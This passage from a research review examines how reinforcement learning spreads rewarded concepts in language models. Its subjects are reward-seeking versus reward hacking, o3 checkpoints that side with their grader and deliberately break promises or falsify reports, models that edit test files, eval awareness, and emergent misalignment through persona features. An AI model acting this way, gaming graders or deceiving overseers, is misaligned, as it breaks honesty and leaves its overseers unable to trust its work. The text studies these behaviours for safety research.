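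A third possibility is that the model responds to familiar strings of characters. If its training tasks often printed "score" and "grade" next to something that affected reward, but rarely printed "evaluation" there, it would respond to the first two words whatever they meant. This could be tested with an unusual synonym such as "marks awarded", which the model should treat like "grade" if it responds to meaning, but ignore if it responds to strings.

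All three explanations remain guesses, because there is only one exception to explain and no published account of the words in o3's training tasks. The result does rule out the simplest account, that the amount of spread depends only on how closely two words are related in topic.

### What models give up for points

It would help to know how much a model already pursues money or points before training changes this. One way to find out is to offer it a choice between points and something else. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) did this with nine models in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, using prompts and no training.

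Keeling and colleagues had nine models choose 1, 2 or 3 and receive that many points. They told each model to maximize its points, but said that choosing 3 would also bring a momentary feeling of pain, rated from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst imaginable. In another version, they said that choosing 2 would bring pleasure instead. They ran every version 50 times. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, all nine models chose 3 every time.

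| Model | Points or avoiding pain | Points or pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gives up a point once the pain is strong enough | Takes the points whatever the pleasure |
| GPT-4o | Gives up a point once the pain is strong enough | Gives up a point once the pleasure is strong enough |
| Command R+ | Gives up a point once the pain is strong enough | Gives up a point more often as pleasure increases |
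| Llama 3.1 405B | Takes the points less often as pain increases | Takes the points less often as pleasure increases |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Avoids pain at any level | Usually takes the points at any level |

The size of the effect varied widely between models. Each step up the pain scale multiplied the odds of choosing 3 by 0.06 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.20 in GPT-4o and by 0.90 in the small Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 would mean no effect. The results were less regular when the scale used words instead of numbers. Command R+ gave up points to avoid intense pain but went back to taking them when the threatened pain was "excruciating".

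These results don't show that points had any value for the models beyond the instruction to maximize them. The points bought nothing, and only one of them was at stake. The models are also two years old. The more useful part for the present question is the method. Keeling and colleagues described the probability of choosing 3 at pain level $i$ with

$$P(3) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 i)}}$$

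and calculated the level at which it falls to one half, $i^* = -\beta_0/\beta_1$. This switch point works like a price. If a model accepts pain up to level 4 for an extra point before RL, and up to level 7 afterwards, points have gained weight in its choices. An experimenter could measure the switch point for dollars, points and a made-up unit in the same game, before and after training on one of them.

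Such a test needs care, because mentioning an incentive may have no effect. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared incentives in six tasks. Models changed their behaviour when the incentive was built into the structure of the task, such as a penalty subtracted from the payoff in a bargaining game or the chance to win or lose in a committee. The average slope of behaviour against the incentive was 0.250 in the bargaining game and 0.181 in the committee. In an inbox-sorting task, the prompt only stated the incentive, and it had no effect, as the researchers had predicted. The pain in Keeling's experiment was also only described in a prompt, but the rules of the game attached it to a particular option.

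The word "reward" in an instruction can similarly have little effect. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play an investment game in which every gamble loses money on average. With a basic prompt, the models went bankrupt in about 19 percent of games. Telling the models to maximize reward did not change this rate, while inviting them to set their own target raised it to about 36 percent. In a slot-machine game, however, the instruction to maximize reward did increase bankruptcies.

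### Vectors made from betting

Lee and colleagues also examined the internals of two of the models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to find out whether different betting games share a representation. They used three games in which the model loses an average of 10 percent of each stake. The slot machine pays three times the bet 30 percent of the time. In the investment game, the model chooses between three gambles of different risk and a safe exit. The "mystery wheel" is a kind of roulette with hidden probabilities.

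For each game, they made a vector from the model's own bets. They scored each round by how much of its balance the model bet compared with what was usual at that balance and stage of the game. The vector is the average activation in the boldest quarter of rounds minus the average in the most cautious quarter. In Gemma, the vectors from different games had these cosine similarities:

| Games | Similarity |
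|---|---|
| Investment game and slot machine | +0.43 |
| Slot machine and mystery wheel | +0.57 |
| Investment game and mystery wheel | +0.67 |

Two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to zero, so the games share a substantial part of what distinguishes bold from cautious betting. Removing the slot-machine vector reduced Gemma's average bet from 6.6 to 2.8 percent of its balance, and Llama's from 21.1 to 15.9 percent. Adding it made both models bet more.

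Lee and colleagues tested whether a vector from one game changes choices in another. For this test, they kept the vector for slot-machine bets, made new ones for choosing risky gambles in the investment game and for spinning the mystery wheel, and combined the three into a fourth. The figures below give each vector's effect in Gemma, measured in standard deviations of the random vectors' effects. They are rough because the comparison used only three random vectors per game.

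| Vector added | Slot machine: size of bet | Investment game: risky choices | Mystery wheel: spins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-machine bets | +6.0 | −2.2 | +3.4 |
| Risky investments | −2.9 | +3.3 | +0.26 |
| Mystery-wheel spins | +4.2 | +3.0 | +0.32 |
| Combination | −3.7 | +3.5 | −0.34 |

Before the test, the researchers predicted the direction of ten effects and set a pass mark of eight. They left out the two combinations of slot machine and wheel because those vectors are nearly perpendicular. Seven effects came out as predicted. All three failures involved the wheel, which Gemma already spun in 82 percent of rounds, leaving little room for an increase.

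The negative numbers reflect effects in the opposite direction. The vector for larger bets on the slot machine made Gemma choose *fewer* risky gambles in the investment game, as Lee and colleagues had predicted from the angles between the vectors. In the investment game, the vectors for large bets and risky gambles point in largely opposite directions (similarity −0.67), which makes sense if the model stakes more when it picks a safer gamble. Boldness with money is therefore not a single trait that rises or falls in every setting. If RL on the trading game strengthened the representation behind large stakes, it could make the model more cautious in its choice of investments.

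Transfer was weaker in Llama. The slot-machine vector increased betting on the slot machine, but the investment-game and wheel vectors shifted behaviour in their own games in the wrong direction.

The study involved no RL, so it provides evidence for shared representations but not about how reward spreads. It also leaves open which shared feature of the three games matters, because they all involve dollars, stakes, luck and a falling balance. Replacing the dollars with points throughout would show how much the vectors' effect depends on money. If vectors from the dollar games still change bets in the point games, the model represents staking itself. If they lose most of their effect, money is part of what they represent.

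### An experiment that would separate the words

The missing experiment would train several copies of one model on the same task, with the same numbers and rewards, and change only the unit. The task could be a game in which the model opens one of five boxes each turn, and each box adds to or subtracts from a total. This would be more neutral than the trading game, where stocks, prices and sales suggest money even if the total is in points. Four copies would each see a different version of the result line: "total money: 90", "total points: 90", "total score: 90" or "total grade: 90". A fifth would play for a made-up unit, such as zorbs.

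Prompts that use different words for reward can easily differ in other ways too. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) gave models several slot-machine games, some for money and some for points. In one prompt, the reward is the sum of "the money you win", and in another it is the sum of "the points you win", which is the right contrast for testing the words. But the money version also involves losses and the points version doesn't, so a difference in behaviour between them could come from the wording or the losses.

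After training, every copy faces the same set of new situations, none of which involve boxes. In each, one option serves the user better and the other yields more of some unit. For example, the model plans a library's opening hours, and the plan that suits readers less would earn the library more points. The experimenter presents each situation once with each of the four words and once with a second made-up unit, plims, that no copy has met in training. In line with the inbox result, the plan should determine the points, so that the incentive is part of the task.

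Let $p_u(v)$ be how often the copy trained on unit $u$ chooses the option with more of unit $v$. The spread from $u$ to $v$ is then

$$T(u \to v) = [\,p_u(v) - p_u(z)\,] - [\,p_c(v) - p_c(z)\,]$$

where $z$ stands for plims and $c$ for the copy trained on zorbs. The first bracket removes a general habit of pursuing larger totals, because such a habit would apply to plims too. The second removes any preference for points over unknown units that the model had from the start. Suppose the copy trained on money chooses more points in 60 percent of cases and more plims in 45 percent, while the copy trained on zorbs chooses them in 50 and 43 percent. The spread from money to points is (60 − 45) − (50 − 43), or 8 percentage points.

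If some choices start out very rare, the experimenter should compare log-odds instead of percentages, since an equal push moves rare choices less.

| Change in the copy trained on money | What training probably strengthened |
|---|---|
| Only choices about money | The word, or a narrow concept of money |
| Money and vouchers, but not scores or grades | Something to spend |
| All four words, but not plims | Something that is good to have more of |
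| Plims as much as the four words | Making any total larger |

Testing more words would make these patterns easier to interpret. "Vouchers" would show whether the effect extends to things that can be spent but are not money. "Cost" should have the opposite effect if the model has learned about desirable quantities, and no effect if it has learned to respond to particular words. Testing "evaluation" and "evaluation result" would show whether the odd result from o3 occurs in a model whose training words are known.

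The overlap is symmetric, so small updates on money should change choices about points about as much as the reverse. If the two effects differ greatly, something other than shared features is probably involved. For instance, the model may already associate money so strongly with success that training on it changes little.

Each unit would need more than one training run, because the maze agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained could end up with different preferences when only the random seed changed. Five runs for each of the five units would total 25, which is feasible with LoRA and a small model.

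## Learning what a score means, or learning to please the grader

As RL went on, o3 followed hints in fields named "score" or "grade" more often. One possible explanation, the association account, is that RL tied the concept of a score to whatever action earns one, much as the trading game could tie money to investing. Another, the grader account, is that the model learned that something grades its answers and used the field as a clue to what the grader rewards. An experiment that changed what o3 checkpoints believed about their grader supports the grader account, but an attempt to repeat it on an open model found no effect.

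### Where the two accounts disagree

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a scoring program in training, a test, or a monitor that watches the model in everyday use. The definition applies whether the model pursues approval for its own sake or to avoid being modified. It excludes systems that earn reward without representing it, the kind Turner expects RL to produce by default. It applies to one kind of task at a time, because a model may think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

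Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, which is earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives examples of each without the other. A well-known game-playing agent that steered its boat in circles to collect reward was hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. A coding model might notice that it could fake its test results, then decide against it because a grader would probably catch it. That model seeks reward without hacking, and its code looks the same as an honest model's.

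The association account and the grader account predict different behaviour in situations like these:

| Situation | "Score" is tied to certain actions | The model acts on beliefs about a grader |
|---|---|---|
| A field offers a score for an even number, the user wants an odd one, and nobody will read the score | Gives an even number | Gives an odd number |
| The word "score" is absent, but the folder contains a file of automatic tests | Works as usual | Writes whatever passes the tests |
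| The grader prefers low scores | Aims for a high score | Aims for a low score |
| The task mentions no grader, but the model learned earlier that its grader likes a certain coding style | Keeps its usual style | Switches to that style |

The file of tests is the weakest of these cases because "test" and "score" are related, so an association with one could spread to the other. A grader that prefers low scores distinguishes the two explanations better, because the two explanations then predict opposite actions.

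The two accounts overlap because "grader" is also a pretrained concept. Ordinary text often describes teachers, examiners and judges, and RL could strengthen that concept like any other. But on the grader account, the effect depends on what the model predicts the grader will favor, so the same concept can lead to opposite actions.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is the obvious experiment, but capable models may treat the statement as a test. In the study by Højmark and colleagues, one model reasoned that it should follow the user because graders would reward that, so its reward-seeking looked like loyalty to the user. Another model treated the stated preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership.

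### Changing a belief through training

Synthetic document fine-tuning avoids this problem by changing the model's belief before the test. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and textbook pages, that treat a false claim as true. The researchers then train the model under study to predict this text, as in pretraining. This training is supervised and uses no reward. The later test does not need to mention the claim.

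Højmark and colleagues started with three choices of Python style that have no correct answer. One is whether to build a list in one line with a "comprehension" or item by item with a for-loop. The others are whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors gracefully or stop at once. For each belief about what the grader rewards, the researchers produced about 4,600 documents totaling 10 million tokens. One is a screencast script in which graders treat comprehensions as a sign of expertise. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on it, because the model being trained could simply imitate such an example.

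An early version of the method, which taught the model only one party's preference, failed. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law favours comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns which style its grader likes might infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them.

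They therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite conflicts. In one copy, the grader $G$ prefers comprehensions ($f$) and another party $D$, such as the users, prefers for-loops ($\neg f$). In the other copy, the preferences are reversed. If $R$ is how often a copy writes comprehensions, the gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means it sides with the other party. Both copies learn from documents about both styles, so reading about comprehensions alone should not create a gap.

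To check the method, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to make three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each meant to please a different party: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the intended party in every case. For instance, the version built to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 percentage points on comprehensions. On the three other sets of tasks, however, the version built to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome gpt-oss-120b's existing leaning.

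### The o3 checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, from early to late in an RL run without safety training. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which served as a control. Each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies, to cover six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions. On average over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so RL had not simply made the model more responsive to any authority it read about.

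The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a test called Broken Promises. It was smaller, and the evidence was mixed, on two other tests, one with realistic programming exercises and one that combined coding with a moral dilemma.

Broken Promises also shows how beliefs about the grader affect honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish the task. For this test, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse. The model broke its promise at these rates:

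| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, which allow for the different starting rates, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The result was similar in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report.

The 87 percent was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it learned from any documents. Nearly all the change therefore came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model keep its promise. Perhaps the late checkpoint already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original rate, probably because all of them mentioned honesty.

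These figures are also relevant to another explanation of why models like o3 cheat. In an online debate about reward hacking in 2025-era models, one commenter suggested that o3 wants to "solve the task" in certain kinds of coding and would not interfere with its reward even if it could. A model with only that drive would have kept breaking its promise whatever the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91 percent of the time once it believed that the grader valued honesty. That checkpoint may still have no interest in reward outside such tasks.

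The association account is harder to rule out completely. The documents mention graders and comprehensions together thousands of times. If RL has made everything linked to graders more influential, a model might write comprehensions without any belief about what earns reward. Training on documents that describe a grader marking comprehensions down, without mentioning for-loops, could settle this. A model that only associates comprehensions with graders would still write more of them, while one that had learned what the grader rewards would write fewer. Højmark and colleagues described every party's preferences in neutral or positive terms, so their experiment did not test this.

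Some of the model's written reasoning refers to reward. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership demanded honesty, then reasoned that graders usually check whether the tests pass. It decided to make the promise and break it, and called this "explicit deception". But such reasoning is a poor measure of reward-seeking. In a separate set of tests, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of transcripts but reasoned about graders in only 30 and 32 percent.

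For evidence from model internals, Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on two other models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. In Opus 4.8, a monitor of the activations detected signs of grader awareness in around 5 percent of sampled RL rollouts, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Fable 5, steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. At least some models therefore seem to represent a grader and use that representation during RL.

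The evidence that the grader's influence grows over an ordinary RL run comes from one run of one model, on mostly short coding tasks. In a public discussion of the paper, a reader expected safety training to strengthen the influence of the leadership's preferences, but thought a company leadership with a firm policy on quotation marks might be hard to take seriously. Documents describing such an odd policy could weaken the leadership's influence at every checkpoint, but they would not easily explain why the grader's influence grew.

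### Models that had learned to cheat

The two accounts also lead to different predictions about models that learn to cheat. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, used RL to train two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks. The models earned reward for passing automatic tests, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the task. Højmark and colleagues then trained the RL-trained models and the originals on the documents about Python style.

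On short Python tasks, the original gpt-oss-120b favoured whichever the grader chose, comprehensions or for-loops, by an average of 33 points, and the version that had learned to cheat favoured it by 86. In Kimi K2.5, the average rose from 2 to 15 points. The other two style choices followed the same trend.

RL on one way of exploiting a grader seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general, which is close to concept-level generalization with "grader" as the concept. A narrow habit of editing test files would not explain a change in how the models build lists, and the documents never mentioned that form of cheating. Other researchers have found that reward hacking can also lead to broader misalignment.

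The difference between the models fits Redwood's impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly and that gpt-oss-120b reasoned more openly about reward. The parties in the documents may also be less relevant to Kimi, since OpenAI did not make it. On Broken Promises, Kimi's gaps were smaller or negative, though the margin of error was large.

### The attempt on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RL. The effect did not appear. vigji did the work during a course called ARENA and released the code, documents and results.

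Olmo was trained with an automatic grader, so the lack of one can't explain the difference. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code* describes a program that ran Olmo's code on test cases and converted the results into reward. The RL method was a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization. The form of fine-tuning is also an unlikely cause. vigji released adapters of the kind that LoRA produces, whereas Højmark and colleagues changed all the weights of the o3 checkpoints, but they also found large gaps when they used LoRA on gpt-oss-120b.

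The models' training histories may matter more. Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation before RL, which may have tied its behaviour more firmly to what users want. o3's RL run may also have been longer and more varied, but OpenAI has not published enough about it to test either idea.

Olmo may also have failed to use what it learned from the documents. A model can recall a belief when asked directly and still not apply it to a task. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result in a new model may be due to the recipe.

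An Olmo model that has learned to cheat would provide a useful check. If the same documents produced a large gap in that model, this would show that the recipe works on Olmo, and the null result would be stronger evidence. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes one such model, a small Olmo model that learned to hack during RL.

RL changed how Olmo 3 responds to tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* compares two versions of the 32-billion-weight model that differ only in about three extra weeks of RL. The version with more RL said roughly twice as often that it might be under evaluation. These remarks were almost absent during pretraining, became common with supervised fine-tuning, dropped sharply with preference optimisation, and increased again with RL.

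A model can notice that it is being tested and still ignore what the grader wants. Højmark and colleagues make this point about "metagaming", by which they mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task. If vigji's null result is correct, RL made Olmo more likely to notice tests but no more likely to try to please graders.

### What a model has read about reward hacking

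The grader account requires a model to have some idea of what a grader is, and much of that idea comes from text. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a 2025 paper by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether such text affects later behaviour. The team wrote two sets of synthetic documents with the help of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one set, Claude aims to maximize reward and always hacks when it can, while in the other it does what the user intends and never hacks. Neither set contains an example of hacking.

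The team continued the pretraining of several models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cut corners, such as a glowing review of a mediocre phone. They also checked the models' notes for reasoning about how to get reward. These are the rates in percent for the two most capable models, an internal one called XL and a version of Claude Haiku:

| Model and behaviour | Before | After "never hacks" | After "always hacks" |
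|---|---|---|---|
| XL: hacking | 4.7 | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| XL: reasoning about reward | 0.5 | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| Haiku: hacking | 4.1 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| Haiku: reasoning about reward | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.5 |

Most of the smaller models changed in the same directions. The two exceptions were a model that did not hack more after the "always hacks" documents and one that did not hack less after the "never hacks" documents.

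XL hacked less after the "never hacks" documents but reasoned about reward more often. Some of those documents claim that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward, and XL seems to have adopted that reasoning. This is Meinke's case of a model that seeks reward without hacking.

The documents also changed behaviour outside these tasks. After a short round of RL that rewarded only the format of their answers, the Haiku models flattered users' political views more often if they had learned from the "always hacks" documents, and less often if they had learned from the others. In Python exercises where the model could overwrite the test that graded it, it tried to do so in 0.09 percent of cases after the "always hacks" documents, compared with 0.02 percent without any documents.

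These changes could happen without the model having beliefs about a grader. The documents describe how Claude behaves, and a model that takes itself to be Claude may behave as they describe. Højmark and colleagues left such descriptions out of their documents for that reason. The Anthropic experiment is therefore better evidence that text can shape a model's behaviour than that models reason about what a grader rewards. It also used far more text on the subject than a model would normally be trained on, with 92 million tokens in one set and 150 million in the other, all at the end of pretraining.

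More realistic training as an assistant removed nearly all the increase in deception and test overwriting and weakened the other effects. The remaining effects tended to be larger after RL than after supervised fine-tuning. Hu, Wright and colleagues suggest this is because RL trains the model on its own answers, which still reflect the documents, while supervised fine-tuning trains it on answers from elsewhere.

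A follow-up experiment tested whether the documents could still affect RL after their effects were no longer visible. Supervised fine-tuning first reduced reasoning about reward to a low level in all the models. The team then ran RL in an environment that rewarded both honest solutions and hacks. All the models hacked more as a result, but those trained on the "always hacks" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others. Training documents can therefore influence what RL strengthens, even when ordinary tests before RL show little sign of it.

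### When varied training favours reward-seeking

Many kinds of behaviour can earn the same reward, so something other than the reward must decide which of them RL strengthens. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a simple mathematical model, argues that the variety of training environments is one such factor. The model sorts rollouts into two kinds. In some, the language model reasons about how to get reward and acts on that. In the rest, it relies on local habits, such as buying the fifth stock on day 3 of the trading game. The expected reward in environment $i$ is

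$$R_i = p_i\, s_i + (1-p_i)\,\ell_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of a reward-seeking rollout, $s_i$ is the average reward of such rollouts, and $\ell_i$ is the average reward of the others. The post calls $s_i$ the reward-seeking skill and $\ell_i$ the local skill.

All three quantities change during training. Reward-seeking becomes more common while $s_i > \ell_i$. Each skill improves with practice, so the skill used in a rare kind of rollout improves slowly. A learnability parameter sets how much a skill gains from a given amount of practice, and other parameters set how much a change in one environment transfers to another.

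In a single environment, reward-seeking that starts out rare can outcompete local habits in two ways. It can start with more skill and keep its lead because local habits are slow to catch up, or it can improve fast enough to overtake them. In the post's main example, reward-seeking starts with a lead and transfers well between environments, while local skills hardly transfer at all, so adding environments favours reward-seeking. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win, and the boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes.

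We can see where this line comes from in a simpler case. Suppose that the tendency to seek reward transfers fully between $N$ identical environments, and that neither skill transfers. While $p$ is small, it grows at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx N p^2 (s-\ell)$$

One factor of $p$ is there because RL can only reinforce what the model tries, and the other because the same push moves a small probability less. The factor $N$ is there because every environment contributes. Local skill, meanwhile, improves at a pace that does not depend on $N$. If $A$ is the lead $s-\ell$ added up over the time it takes local skill to catch up, reward-seeking takes over when $N$ exceeds about

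$$N^* \approx \frac{1}{p_0 A}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting value of $p$. For example, let reward-seeking rollouts earn 0.5 at the start and the others 0.2, with a learnability of 1 for both skills. Then $A$ is about 1.1. A model that seeks reward in 1 percent of rollouts needs about 90 environments for the habit to take over, and one that does so in 0.1 percent needs about 900.

The starting rate of reasoning about reward matters as much as the number of environments. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* reaches the related conclusion that the solution RL finds can depend on which strategies the model tries at the beginning. The "always hacks" documents raised Haiku's rate of reasoning about reward from 0.1 to 4.5 percent, which in the simple case would reduce the number of environments needed by a factor of 45.

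The main result depends heavily on the assumption about transfer. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Someone replied that much abstract reasoning is probably like this. RL on maths improved common-sense answers in one of the models Shi and colleagues studied, so skills other than reward-seeking can transfer widely. If they transfer as well as reward-seeking does, more variety need not favour reward-seeking.

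The toy model also assumes that improving at a task in one kind of rollout does not help in the other. In practice, a model that reasons about its grader still has to write working code, and it can use what it learned in other rollouts. The author expects this transfer to make reward-seeking more likely to win. The reader who brought up arithmetic also objected that reasoning about reward takes extra work, and that training would do little to preserve it if local habits earned as much reward without it.

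Training on varied environments favours whatever they have in common, as in the earlier example of ten games that shared money features. Mixing games about dollars, points and exam marks weakens the association between reward and any one of these units. But every game has a grader, so the same mixture could strengthen the association between reward and the grader.

*Physics of RL* proposes an experiment to measure the transfer directly. Researchers would use supervised fine-tuning to make reasoning about reward more common, run RL in a single environment, and test whether that reasoning spreads to other environments more than local habits do. They would then repeat the RL with more environments to see whether a model that starts with a weaker tendency to seek reward also ends up seeking it.

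## Traits: when the rewarded concept is a kind of character

A trait is a broad disposition in how a model acts, such as honesty, caution or willingness to cheat. Reasoning about how to earn reward is also a trait, because a model can do it in any task, whether the text mentions dollars, exam marks or neither. Money is a topic, which is something a situation is about. RL can change traits far outside the training tasks. When OpenAI rewarded honest and careful answers to health questions, the model also cheated less on programming tasks. Rewarding a model for cheating has had less consistent effects. Some models also began to lie and sabotage, while others only cheated more.

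### Topics and traits

The trading game could teach either kind of concept. If a trained model favours the reserve in the charity's budget, it may have become more responsive to money, or it may have become greedy. An experimenter could distinguish the two possibilities by asking the model to divide the credit for a research paper between itself and a colleague. There is no money to gain, so only a greedy model should claim more than its share. The model that Jiao and colleagues rewarded for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma may have changed in character, since the change also appeared in a psychological test of narcissism.

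Traits may spread further than topics because updates spread through shared features. Features for money are active only when money comes up, but features for the speaker's character could be active in every reply, since every reply has a speaker.

Such features probably come from pretraining. Marks and colleagues propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, an update that alters the assistant's character should alter its behaviour on every subject. These features represent what the speaker is like, so they differ in kind from the functional welfare axis, which tracks how things are going.

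### Narrow training on bad answers

The best-known evidence for this account comes from supervised fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that humans should be enslaved. They called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate of malicious answers was 20 percent on eight selected questions but 6 percent on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

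Betley and colleagues also trained a model on nearly the same flawed code, presented as material for a security course, and most of the effect disappeared. The model therefore seems to have learned from what the answers implied about whoever wrote them.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

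To find the cause, they fitted a sparse autoencoder to the pretrained version of GPT-4o and looked for features that had become more active in the misaligned models. They kept the ten features that changed behaviour most when turned up or down. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is typically active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

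Six of the other nine features involve sarcasm, such as mock advice, so the models did not simply become evil. A model that gives absurd car advice may be playing a satirist as much as a villain. Models trained on obviously wrong answers also produced more satirical replies than those trained on subtly wrong ones.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four open models, again with supervised training. Amplifying a single feature produced misaligned answers in up to 62 percent of cases. When they searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

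Nadaf tested whether the structure exists before the harmful training, using a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The model processed the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker. Nadaf found a few directions in each of four unrelated domains, and those from different domains overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would.

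Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad examples. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, whereas removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4 percent of cases. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show that they cause only the spread of that behaviour into broader misalignment. The model had already been trained as an assistant, so the directions may not come from pretraining.

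*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. When the misaligned models answered the same question repeatedly in the same role, their answers became less consistent. Behavior that looks like a new character may therefore come partly from the model being less able to maintain a consistent one.

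### Rewarding bad advice

A reward is a single number, so it conveys much less about a character than the thousands of written answers used in supervised training can. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether RL also causes broad misalignment by training the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. They did this separately for code and for advice on health, law and car maintenance. In many of these domains, the model became misaligned on unrelated questions, and the effect grew during training. They conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

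The trained models' outputs sometimes described the character they were adopting. One model's reasoning referred to a "bad boy" persona, and other models' outputs mentioned DAN, a character people use to get chatbots to break their rules. Such characters appeared much less often in the outputs of models rewarded for accurate advice. This is evidence from RL that a type of character was involved, although the analysis of internal features covered the supervised models.

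The starting model also mattered more in RL than in supervised training. A version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version, while in the supervised experiments on GPT-4o, safety training made no meaningful difference. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because RL reinforces answers the model already gives.

### Rewarding good character

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tried the opposite at OpenAI in 2026. They listed fifteen beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong. A language model wrote realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure in twelve domains. In one, a manager wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a visit in 50 minutes, which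 would take a risky software update. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer, and answers that met them earned more reward.

These conversations made up 5 percent of the training data, and ordinary RL tasks made up the rest. A baseline model received the same amount of RL on ordinary tasks alone. According to OpenAI's blog summary of the study (2026), neither model first learned the desired behaviour from synthetic documents.

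The researchers compared the two models on 53 evaluations of deception, cheating, safety, health advice and similar matters, none of them used in training. The trait-trained model did better on 44, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and three losses were statistically significant.

A second run gives better evidence of how far the trait generalizes, because all of its trait conversations were about health. That model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, by an average of 11.3 points. On programming tasks that cannot be solved honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A third run left out health and science, and the model still improved on health evaluations, so the improvement did not depend on the evaluations sharing a topic with the training conversations.

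Another control used the same conversations and changed only the reward. When the grader rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven under the original reward. The topics and wording of the conversations therefore can't explain the difference. Of the RL studies covered so far, this one comes closest to isolating the rewarded concept, although the concept is a set of traits and not a word like "money".

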